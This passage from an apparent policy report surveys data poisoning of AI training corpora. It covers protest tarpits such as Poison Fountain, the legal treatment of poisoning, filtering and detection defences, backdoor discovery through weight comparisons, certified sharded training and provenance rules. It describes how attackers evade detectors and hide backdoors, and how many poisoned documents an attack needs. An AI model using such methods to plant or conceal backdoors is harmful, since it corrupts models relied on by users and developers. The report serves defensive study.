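Website owners can use a cruder tool called Nepenthes, which generates endless slow pages whose links lead only to more such pages. A crawler that enters wastes time and computing power. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze to Trap AI Crawlers In* described the tool in January 2025. Its creator warns on their website that the code is deliberately malicious.

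Nepenthes mainly wastes a crawler's resources, whereas a later program called Iocaine also aims to poison the model. In Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, its creator, Nagy, said one purpose was to help rights holders wall off valuable content. The garbage it serves is meant for crawlers that ignore robots.txt. Ars Technica found no way to verify that it harms any model. A page from one such site got into FineWeb, but one page of nonsense among billions of documents would have no noticeable effect.

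Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, has a broader aim. The group behind it calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and writes on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the group asks website owners to hide links to a supply of faulty computer code where crawlers will find them. A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies. Landymore could not say how many sites had joined or whether developers would filter the code out.

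Better opt-outs would not satisfy people who want to stop the technology altogether. The idea of using data poisoning against technology companies also predates today's chatbots. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) reported that researchers at Northwestern University had proposed it as a way for the public to bargain with these companies, alongside "data strikes", in which people withhold their data.

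By August 2026 a Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success was getting a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected this. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) gives another example, in which Google's AI summaries described a cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese.

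AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the rabies story, but summarising recent posts is again retrieval, not training. None of these reports shows that a protest group has changed a trained model. The groups want to make AI useless, which is difficult because the damage to a model's general quality depends on the share of bad text in its training data. If all 46,000 followers posted 100 comments of 50 tokens each, they would produce 230 million tokens, or about 0.004% of the Dolma 3 training mix, before any filtering. They might have more success with a narrow trigger or an obscure subject, but that would not make AI useless.

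Reddit has taken no action against the group. A spokesperson told AdNews that the group's content is "clearly satire" and so would not generally count as misleading under Reddit's rules. A filter may be worse than Reddit's moderators at recognising the satire.

### Hacking law

As well as unauthorised access, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causing damage to a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data, a program or a system, which sounds much like poisoning.

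Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, concluded that poisoning probably violates this damage rule. They thought it would not break the access rule if courts read that rule narrowly, as the Supreme Court did a year later in *Van Buren*. But they were considering a user who feeds bad data to a company's AI service. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users and was making racist remarks within a day.

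Calo, Evtimov and colleagues were less sure in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018). They imagined a lender that asks the public to rate pictures of behaviour as risky or cautious. Teenagers upload thousands of skateboarding pictures, all rated cautious, and one of them, a skateboarder, then gets a loan and defaults. A court might treat this like planting malicious code, or it might equally decide that the teenagers only used the system as its designers had built it. A court reached the second conclusion about a gambler who found a sequence of buttons that made a poker machine pay out.

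Someone who poisons a page on their own site fits the statute less well than either example, because the crawler comes to them. They don't break into anything, and the developer arguably authorised the transmission by requesting the page. Serving poison only to identified crawlers looks worse, because it shows whose computers the owner meant to affect. Sullivan's *Fighting Fire with Venom* presents an experimental tool that does this and acknowledges the legal and ethical dilemmas. Poison Fountain's statement that it wants to inflict damage would also help a prosecutor prove intent. A seller who praises its own shears could argue that it wanted a recommendation and did not intend to impair anything.

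Whether poisoning someone else's site counts as hacking depends on the method. Breaking into an account to change a page does. After *Van Buren*, posting a misleading comment where anyone can comment probably doesn't, even if the site's terms forbid it. A commenter who gets round a ban has a weaker defence.

Proof is another obstacle. Calo and colleagues note that, outside special cases such as threats to public safety, the Act requires at least $5,000 of damage. Retraining a large model costs far more than that, but a developer would have to show that this poison, among billions of documents, made retraining necessary.

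UK law may fit poisoning better. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers an unauthorised act in relation to a computer by someone who knows it is unauthorised and intends to impair a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the High Court held that a company that accepts emails does not thereby consent to a flood of them sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue that a crawler's operator likewise consents to receiving web pages but not to sabotage. The defence would answer that Lennon sent his emails to the company, while the crawler fetched the page itself, perhaps even though the site's robots.txt disallowed it.

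### Contract, consumer law and sanctions

Contract law gives the developer little help. A commenter may breach the terms of the site that hosts the comment, but the claim then belongs to the site's owner, who has probably lost very little. Someone who publishes on their own site usually has no contract with the developer. A supplier who sells the developer a dataset does have one, and Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* advises UK companies to demand warranties about data from their AI vendors.

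Consumer law is the most promising tool against sellers, because a regulator doesn't need to show that a model changed. *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (Chen and Zhu, 2026), by two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, explains how this works in China. GEO is lawful in itself, even when a company publishes the same true information many times. But inventing rankings, scores or expert reviews can break the laws on advertising and unfair competition, even if no chatbot cites them and no customer believes them. Both the company that orders the fabrication and the agency that writes it can be liable.

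A regulator would need much more evidence to show that a seller had disrupted the AI service itself. Chen and Zhu note that a chatbot's use of false information doesn't necessarily amount to disruption, and that its answers vary between attempts. They recommend repeated tests over time and records of what the seller published and when. They consider it harder to deal with a seller who selects and repeats roughly true statements until the overall picture is misleading.

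The United States and Britain have comparable rules. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews and allows civil penalties. Britain banned them in April 2025, and its competition regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. These rules could raise q × S considerably for a pruning-tool company, but they don't apply to an activist or to an artist who sells nothing through the deception. In the United States, the First Amendment also protects many false statements that are neither fraudulent nor defamatory.

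Governments can sanction named state propagandists, freezing their assets and forbidding business with them. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it accused of spreading election disinformation through a large network of websites. US sanctions hurt operators who need American banks or hosting companies, but have little effect on an operator who stays in Russia and uses neither. US sanctions law largely exempts informational materials, so copying a sanctioned outlet's public pages is probably lawful. The EU has banned the distribution of RT's content since 2022, but it is unclear whether the ban covers RT articles in a training corpus.

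### Self-protection or sabotage

There is a reasonable case for treating artists more gently than saboteurs, though hacking law is too unsettled to call poisoning a "legal self-help technique", as the lawyer Bick (2024) does. An artist who uses Glaze alters only their own pictures, and a developer who leaves those pictures alone suffers no harm. The artist may also have no affordable legal remedy. Calo and colleagues compare someone who wears make-up to confuse facial recognition with someone who alters a stop sign so that driverless cars misread it. Both trick a machine in much the same way, yet most people would want the law to tolerate the make-up.

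Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) stretches the argument to cover sabotage, placing poisoning in a tradition that includes the Montgomery bus boycott and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. The boycott is a poor comparison because its participants acted openly and withheld their own fares. The salted sugar is a closer one, but it also shows the problem with this kind of sabotage, which is that it harms customers.

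Harm to bystanders is the best argument against a broad exemption. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". A model that writes worse code also affects programmers who never scraped anything. Nightshade raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because a model that draws cats when asked for dogs does so for every user. Wilkowski doubts that such methods count as resistance, even though they easily expose the weaknesses of AI systems.

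An exemption would also be easy to abuse. A propagandist could describe hostile pages as protection for its own articles, and a court would have trouble disproving it. Courts also can't rely on whether anyone got hurt alone. Calo and colleagues point out that altered road signs don't always cause accidents, while the make-up could help a shoplifter.

A narrower rule could depend on whether the poisoner owned the work, gave crawlers clear notice to stay away, and limited the effect to those that ignored the notice. An artist who uses Glaze comes close to meeting it if they also opt out. A decoy maze behind a robots.txt ban might qualify if it only wastes a crawler's time, but less easily if it is meant to damage the model. Poison Fountain and planted comments would not qualify. The rule would work best if developers had to respect the notice. Otherwise, it would excuse the poison while leaving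 the artist with the same reason to use it.

Security researchers need separate protection, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exemption for them. Calo et al. and Siva Kumar et al. both worry that the Act discourages people from testing real systems. A researcher who wanted to trace a harmless marker from a public page into a commercial model would have to consider the risk of prosecution.

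## How developers can keep poison out or limit the damage

A propagandist in Moscow or an anonymous commenter has little to fear from the courts, so developers depend mostly on their own defences. They apply most of these before training, because discarding a document is much easier than undoing what a model has learned from it.

### Checks at collection

If a dataset consists of web addresses, the strongest check is to compare each file's hash with the one the dataset's compiler published. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, a standard hash function designed so that nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. The check therefore stops an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and swaps the pictures.

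However, the check can't tell a swapped image from one that was only resized or recompressed. When Carlini and colleagues rechecked a dataset of 3.3 million images, requiring exact matches would have discarded 62% of the pictures still online. Perceptual hashes, which describe what a picture looks like, tolerate resizing, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Neither kind of hash helps if the page was already poisoned when the compiler first visited.

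An easier check uses domain registration records. When somebody registers a lapsed domain, the public record normally shows a new creation date, so a downloader could skip any domain created after the dataset came out. This would keep the resized photographs, but it would miss a domain that its owner sold directly, because a sale doesn't change the creation date. It would also drop domains whose honest owners forgot to renew and registered them again. Carlini and colleagues did not test this check.

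They estimated how much two changes to Wikipedia's snapshots would help. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer time an edit to the snapshot and would have to keep it in place all day. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so roughly nine articles in ten would be safe from a single edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made during that day. They estimated that extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. The text would be a day older, which hardly matters for training. An attacker could still get past both defences by repeatedly restoring an edit from new accounts, choosing an article that nobody watches, or making a change too subtle for editors to notice.

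Common Crawl has no editors and no trusted copy to check it against. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting content only if it appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to poison many of them. But this rule would exclude original advice on a hobbyist's site and let in the Pravda network, which publishes the same stories on dozens of sites.

Developers can also choose sources by name. An exclusion list takes little effort and blocks known problem sites, but it misses copies of their content elsewhere. For example, a list of known Chinese government and news domains would have missed about 88% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state media. An allowlist, which admits only approved sites, also blocks new propaganda sites. However, it excludes hobbyists' sites as well, and it doesn't filter out comments planted under articles on approved sites.

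Graf and colleagues propose a milder rule of giving less weight to pages where people can post without an account. Stricter default settings in WordPress, a popular publishing system, could also close many open comment forms, because WordPress runs on 85% of the pages where the researchers found comment systems.

### What curation removes

Developers could also separate comments from articles when they extract text. Graf and colleagues found comment sections by looking for the code of common comment systems, and developers could use the same method to delete comments or filter them more strictly. Deleting them is safer, but on a programming forum the replies are often the most useful part.

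They also propose comparing copies of a page from different crawls and flagging any new text from users. Neither proposal has test results yet. The comparison would often be impossible because there would be no earlier copy: about 35% of the addresses in Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl were new to the archive. Ordinary pages also gain comments every day, so the comparison would flag harmless text too. A developer might do better to keep only comments that appear in several successive crawls, which would give moderators time to delete spam. An attacker could still get past this filter by posting early on a site with no moderator.

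Removing duplicates works only against attackers who reuse text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced the output of three decoy and poisoning sites in Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026. One site reused pages, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. The other two, including Poison Fountain, generate fresh text, and removing duplicates eliminated only 16 of their 525 captures. In Graf and colleagues' test, removing duplicate documents had no effect on planted comments, presumably because each comment was in a different article.

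Quality filters mainly judge form. Researchers collected 2,000 samples from Poison Fountain for *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Three people checked 322 of them by hand and found errors such as broken logic, misused functions or invented facts in 68% of those. The filters that selected training data for StarCoder2, a family of open models that write computer code, passed 93.6% of the code samples and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. That training data comes from code repositories, so somebody would have to upload the faulty code there first. The filters removed most decoy pages of nonsense, but a small change in punctuation raised the share that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%.

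Language models did not reliably find the errors. The researchers gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the humans was 0.92, while agreement between the models and the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

Rewriting, by contrast, destroys most triggers, as Graf and colleagues found, but leaves about two thirds of planted claims intact. It also takes far more compute than filtering, because a model has to generate every document again.

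### Detectors built to find poison

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect poison directly in collections of pictures with text. An attacker can make each example look harmless, but the examples must still push the model toward the same behaviour. This can leave a pattern across the collection, such as an unusual phrase in the captions of many unrelated pictures.

TraceGuard uses existing models to find the examples most similar to each picture and each caption, then checks whether the two sets of neighbours fit together. It also counts repeated phrases and tests whether a caption fits its picture better with a phrase removed. It ranks every example on these measurements, looks for ones that rank high on several, and sets its own cut-off for removal. The table gives averages over 19 attacks.

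| Detector | Poison removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC, which uses AI models to check whether picture and text agree | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIPScore, which measures how similar picture and text are | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| Detect-CLIP, which looks for examples with unusual neighbours | 7.4% | 3.8% |

These results do not carry over to a web crawl. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison in one attack, TraceGuard missed the attack at all four rates they tried below 5%. In a crawl, ten thousand poisoned documents among a billion clean ones would be only 0.001% of the total.

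An attacker who knows how a defence works can also adapt to it. In one test, varying the wording cut the share of poison removed to 12.7%, and the attack then succeeded 16.5% of the time instead of 1.6%. But changes that evade detection sometimes weaken the attack itself. In another attack, changing both the pictures and the wording cut detection to 1%, but also cut the success rate against an undefended model from 87.4% to 8.1%.

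Poison seems harder to detect in plain text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge on fine-tuning data in which about 2% of the examples were poisoned. The best configuration found 40% of the poisoned examples and most found none, because the poisoned examples looked like ordinary ones on the same subject.

### How much a filter can afford to miss

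The share of poison that a filter catches is called its recall. If m poisoned documents are enough for an attack and the attacker places n, the filter stops the attack only if

recall > 1 − m/n.

If m is 250, as in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, and an attacker places 10,000 documents, the filter must catch more than 97.5% of them. The last column shows how many documents would get past a filter that performs as well as TraceGuard does on average.

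| Documents placed | Recall needed | Left by a filter with 98.4% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 75% | 16 |
| 10,000 | More than 97.5% | 160 |
| 100,000 | More than 99.75% | 1,600 |

Even 160 may be too many, because in that experiment 100 documents failed, 250 worked, and nobody tested the numbers in between. A cautious developer would aim to leave no more than 100, which means catching at least 99% of 10,000. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters must catch nearly all the poison, and add that poison written as ordinary technical prose gives a filter little to detect.

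Removing most of the poison doesn't always stop an attack. In one of its failures, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate check, removing only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had found left the success rate at 79.0%, while removing every poisoned example reduced it to 1.6%.

Several imperfect filters can remove more poison together than any one would alone, if they miss different documents. The Dolma 3 extraction and filters remove about 96% of planted comments, although they aren't designed to detect poison, so about 400 of 10,000 posted comments would remain. A detector that caught half of those would leave about 200. But the ordinary filters remove so many planted comments mostly because they are strict with everything, and they also discard about 93% of pages with genuine comments.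 A fluent false claim that passes one filter may well pass the next.

### What false alarms cost

A developer could raise recall by flagging more documents, but most of the extra ones would be clean, because almost everything in a crawl is. The next table assumes one billion clean documents, 10,000 poisoned ones and a filter with 98.4% recall.

| Share of clean documents flagged | Clean documents lost | Lost for each poisoned document caught |
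|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 54 million | About 5,500 |
| 1% | 10 million | About 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | About 100 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | About 1 |

People couldn't sort out the mistakes by hand. Checking 54 million documents at one minute each would take 900,000 hours, or about 450 years of full-time work for one person.

Still, the developer may not need to check the flagged documents. Ettinger and colleagues used only about a third of the documents left after removing duplicates, and when Fan and colleagues removed 8% of a corpus, scores on general tests hardly changed. If false alarms were random, discarding another 5% to remove most of the poison would be a small loss.

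Filters probably don't remove genuine text at random. TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the examples in poison-free collections from a single source and 20% in a mixed one, which suggests that it flags some ordinary variety as an attack. Li and colleagues warn that uneven removal could change the make-up of what remains. Losing genuine text in a small language or about an obscure medicine would leave even less to compete with a planted claim.

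Researchers don't always report these costs. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) examined defences against poisoned pages in retrieval and found that methods that missed almost no poisoned pages had very different false-alarm rates. Some achieved their results by blocking most of the harmless documents. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate.

### After training

A developer who suspects that poison got through can keep training the model on clean data. This is much cheaper than starting again, but it works best when the developer knows what the poison taught the model. If the model has learned a false claim about a medicine, for example, the developer can add accurate text about that medicine. The developer can't choose data to counter a backdoor in this way without knowing its trigger, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments such a backdoor survived three stages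 of clean post-training.

Poison is difficult to test for. General ability tests did not distinguish Hu and colleagues' poisoned models from clean ones, and nobody can try every possible trigger. False claims that a model has learned are easier to find, because a tester can ask about the subject in many ways and compare the answers with a trusted reference. Alber and colleagues checked medical answers against a database of known medical relationships and caught 91.9% of harmful statements.

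Comparing two versions of a model can reveal a backdoor without using its trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to plant several backdoors. One made the model mention whales whenever a trigger appeared. Their best method for comparing each altered model with the original found the directions in which the weights had changed most and translated these into lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word connected with the hidden behaviour was among the first ten.

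This would be less useful to a real investigator, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. Someone who didn't would have to notice that "whale" was out of place. In the test with a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, the method also flagged refusal words in a harmless model trained on the same prompts.

Attackers can also evade the comparison. Training a model to behave normally without the trigger hid backdoors from methods that compare outputs or internal activity. Rearranging the model's internal units, which doesn't change its behaviour, hid them from methods that compare weights. No single method withstood both tricks. But someone who only plants web pages could use neither, because both require control over the training or the finished model.

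The bigger obstacle for pretraining is that the comparison needs a clean earlier version, which a model poisoned from the start of pretraining doesn't have. A developer could compare a model before and after training it on a new crawl, but a backdoor would be only one of the many changes from that training.

Developers can try to trace a suspicious answer back to the training documents that led to it. The simplest way is to search the training corpus for the same wording, which the Allen Institute for AI lets the public do for its Olmo models. A match shows that the text was in the corpus, but not that it caused the answer, and the search may miss a claim that was paraphrased. Other methods estimate how much an answer would change if a given document had been absent, but they need far more computation. Both approaches require the developer to have kept the corpus. Even a good search might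 miss indirect poison like that of Bouaziz and colleagues, which never contains the planted answer.

If the model works as an agent, a developer can also limit what it may do without a person's approval. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than trying to guarantee clean data.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that an attacker who changes up to a certain number of training documents cannot change a particular answer. The usual method splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. A poisoned document is in only one shard, so it can corrupt only one vote.

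The proof assumes the worst, namely that a single poisoned document gives the attacker complete control of that vote. Each one can then take a vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which closes the gap by two. If the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, the result is safe against k changed documents when

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

If the vote is 60 to 30, for example, changing 14 documents can't change the result. This guarantee holds even if nobody finds the poison, however cleverly the attacker words it.

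Language models make this harder because they write one token at a time, and changing an early token affects all later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to deal with this. It distinguishes stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output.

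Suppose 51 of 100 models vote to begin an answer with "You" and 49 vote for "To". One or two poisoned documents could change the first word, so the choice has almost no stability, but the change is harmless. To force a dangerous word that no model chose, an attacker would need to switch 34 votes to it, enough to overtake both "You" and "To". Validity is therefore often much easier to guarantee than stability, and it is closer to what a developer cares about.

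Ghitu and Wicker split the training data, trained a model on each part and had the models vote. For an agent's use of tools, they could certify that the output would stay valid if up to 0.5% of the training data were changed. The method also cut the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. They tested it in post-training, where datasets are small and the models can all start from the same pretrained model. If that pretrained model is already poisoned, every vote may be corrupt, and the guarantee doesn't cover this case.

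Protecting pretraining itself would mean splitting the whole corpus. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the leading answer would need to be ahead by 501 votes, so the developer would need at least 501 models that all agreed. Splitting the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Dolma 3 training mix among 501 models would give each about 11.8 billion, enough for about 600 million weights by the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight. The developer would have 501 small, weak models instead of one capable model, and would have to run all of them for every token of every answer. Withstanding 10,000 poisoned documents would take at least 20,001 models.

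Training many small models on separate shards need not take more computation than training one model on all the data, so the extra computation comes mainly when the models are used. Ghitu and Wicker describe the resulting delay in producing answers as an open challenge. Fine-tuning only part of each model speeds up answers but weakens the guarantee.

### What developers disclose

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its filters and its corpus, so Graf and colleagues could measure what gets through the filters. Commercial developers disclose less. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild*, operators of commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store.

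The leading companies describe their data in general terms. OpenAI says in its 2025 system card for GPT-5, a document about the model's training and safety, that its sources include public web pages, material from partners and data from users, and that it filters for quality and risk. Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and classifying documents in its 2025 system card for Claude 4. Neither description includes the figures an outsider would need to judge a defence against poisoning, such as how much poison the filters catch in tests and how much clean text they remove.

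Anthropic's researchers have also helped run some of the main poisoning experiments, including Souly and colleagues' and Hu and colleagues'. That shows the company takes the problem seriously, but the experiments used models trained for research, so they don't measure how well it protects its own products.

Companies have a reason to keep their filters secret, because an attacker who has a filter can test text against it. Graf and colleagues gained little when they tried this on the public Dolma 3 filters, but one experiment isn't conclusive. A company could still publish its filters' error rates without releasing the filters.

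## Provenance rules that regulators could impose

Developers have reasons not to disclose their training data, so some governments now require them to describe it. Investigators of poisoning need the data's provenance, a record of where each piece came from, when it was collected and how it was processed afterwards. Existing rules require parts of that record, mostly to benefit copyright owners.

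### The EU's public summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a provider to name the large public datasets it used, describe its other sources and give the date when it last collected data. If the provider ran its own crawlers, it must also identify them and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

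The list covers only what the provider scraped or had scraped on its behalf. A provider who downloads Common Crawl has to name it as a public dataset but does not have to name the domains inside it. So a provider could have trained a model on the roughly 40,000 Pravda articles that DFRLab found in Common Crawl without naming the site in the summary.

If a developer had collected those articles with its own crawler, the site would almost certainly be on the list. Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl averaged about 64 pages per domain. At most a tenth of domains can have ten times the average, so any site with more than about 650 pages in such a crawl would be in the top 10% by page count. An attacker could stay off the list by spreading pages over many small domains. The list also wouldn't reveal a comment planted under a newspaper article, because it would show only the newspaper's domain.

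It is also unclear how to draw up the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that there was uncertainty about whether the 10% applies to each type of content or to all content combined, and about how to measure size.

The summary gives little information about how much each source contributed. For text, a provider ticks one of three boxes: fewer than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range. Providers have to name only large public datasets, meaning those that exceed 3% of all the public datasets of that type used in training. A provider with a mix like Dolma 3's, where Wikipedia supplied 0.04%, would not have to name Wikipedia.

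The mandatory summary does not cover pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering. The date of last collection can still help an investigator tell retrieval from training. If a false story first appeared online after that date, and the developer hasn't trained the model further since, the model must have got the story from something other than its training data.

The Commission requires the summary for reasons of copyright, data protection, diversity, research and competition, but not security. The summary has a section on removing illegal content, but false claims about a medicine or a war are usually legal, so that section would rarely cover them.

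### What developers have published

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The first developers to comply were mostly small. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents against 242 criteria. Apertus, the Swiss open model, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Phi-4 got a D and an F.

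The large companies have since published many more summaries. By 2 December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker based on the same method, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab thought should have one but didn't. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. Baguettotron and Monad, two models from the small French developer Pleias, got an A+ in both categories.

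These grades measure how complete and usable a summary is. The assessors can't see the training data, so a well-presented false summary could get an A. The method also favours developers with less to explain. Bria AI, which trains image models only on licensed data, scored well partly because the template requires little detail about licensed sources.

The omissions in the summaries matter more for poisoning than the grades the summaries received. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version. Common Crawl's archives are public, so naming the version would let a researcher check whether it contained a planted page, without revealing the developer's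 secrets.

### Security duties that start later

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate a training dataset (data poisoning). But according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or serve as safety components in regulated products. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because many people use it.

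Article 10 also covers only high-risk systems. Developers of these systems must manage their data properly, which includes knowing where it came from, and their datasets must be representative and as free of errors as possible. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues object in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that this places duties on developers but none on the people who supply the data. They worry about machine-generated text spoiling future training sets, but the same gap exists for poisoned data, because a company that sells a carelessly collected dataset has no direct duty under Article 10 to check it.

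Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, these delays are 16 and 12 months, and the regulation did not roll back anything already in force.

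Article 55, which is in force, sets separate duties for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The article does not mention data poisoning, and planting a web page does not clearly fit the usual sense of cybersecurity, since nobody breaks into anything. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

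Providers can show that they meet their duties by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories fill in a form that covers how they obtained and selected their data and how they detect unsuitable sources. The form is closer to what a poisoning investigator needs than the public summary is, but signatories give it to the AI Office on request, not to the public. The Act requires similar documentation from providers who don't sign, except for open-source models below the systemic-risk level.

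### California, China and voluntary guidance

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the summary's twelve categories, which include how the developer acquired and cleaned the data and whether it contains copyrighted or private material. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. That description would fit almost any large developer, whether its corpus was clean or heavily poisoned.

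xAI challenged even this law, arguing that it takes the company's trade secrets and forces the company to speak. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI has appealed. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the trade secret xAI claims is its judgment about which datasets to use and how. The institute doubts that the trade-secret argument will succeed.

China goes further than the EU or California in screening sources. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets security requirements for generative AI services. Before collecting from a source, a developer must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The developer must also check again after collection, keep records of what it collected, and respect refusals such as a robots.txt ban. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators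 draw on these requirements when they decide whether to register a public chatbot.

The Chinese rules would catch a spam site but probably not a careful attacker. The 2024 technical document behind the standard calls for people to check at least 4,000 random items from the whole corpus, of which at least 96% must pass. If 0.001% of the documents are poisoned, the chance that a sample of 4,000 contains one is about 4%. The rules also define harmful content partly by political criteria, such as damage to the nation's honour, so the scripted state news that Waight and colleagues found in training data would presumably pass.

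The most relevant official advice on poisoning is not binding. The US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance describes Carlini and colleagues' attacks on lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots, and recommends hashes, digital signatures and a record of data changes that nobody can edit undetected. A 2024 guide to secure development of generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises developers to check training data for signs of poisoning and to track its provenance where they know it. NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning also includes poisoning.

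| Rule or guidance | Mainly serves | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary, Article 53 | Copyright, then privacy | Yes |
| EU Article 10 | Data quality and fairness | Not yet |
| EU Article 15(5) | Security | Not yet |
| EU Article 55 | Safety and security | Yes, for the most powerful models |
| EU Code of Practice | Copyright, safety and security | Only a voluntary commitment |
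| California's AB 2013 | Copyright, privacy and consumer information | Yes |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Content control and security | Formally no, but it affects registration |
| *AI Data Security* | Security | No |
| NIST guidance | Security | No |

The binding rules that cover ordinary chatbots therefore mostly protect copyright and privacy, while the guidance on poisoning is voluntary. A regulator who wanted binding rules on poisoning could choose from several duties.

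### Manifests and stored copies

A manifest has one entry per document, which records the document's web address, when it was collected, a hash of its content and the steps the developer applied to it. At 200 bytes per entry, a manifest for ten billion documents, roughly the size of the Dolma 3 pool, would take up about 2 terabytes, which is cheap to store.

A date in the developer's own file proves little. Burden and colleagues point out that people can easily change date stamps. A better method uses hashes to commit the developer to the whole corpus without publishing it:

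1. The developer computes a hash of every document.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one hash remains.
3. It sends that final hash to an independent service, which signs it together with the date.

Changing, adding or removing a document would change the final hash. If an investigator asks about a page, the developer can prove that it was in the corpus by showing the page and about 34 intermediate hashes, which total roughly a kilobyte. The hashes reveal nothing readable about the other ten billion documents.

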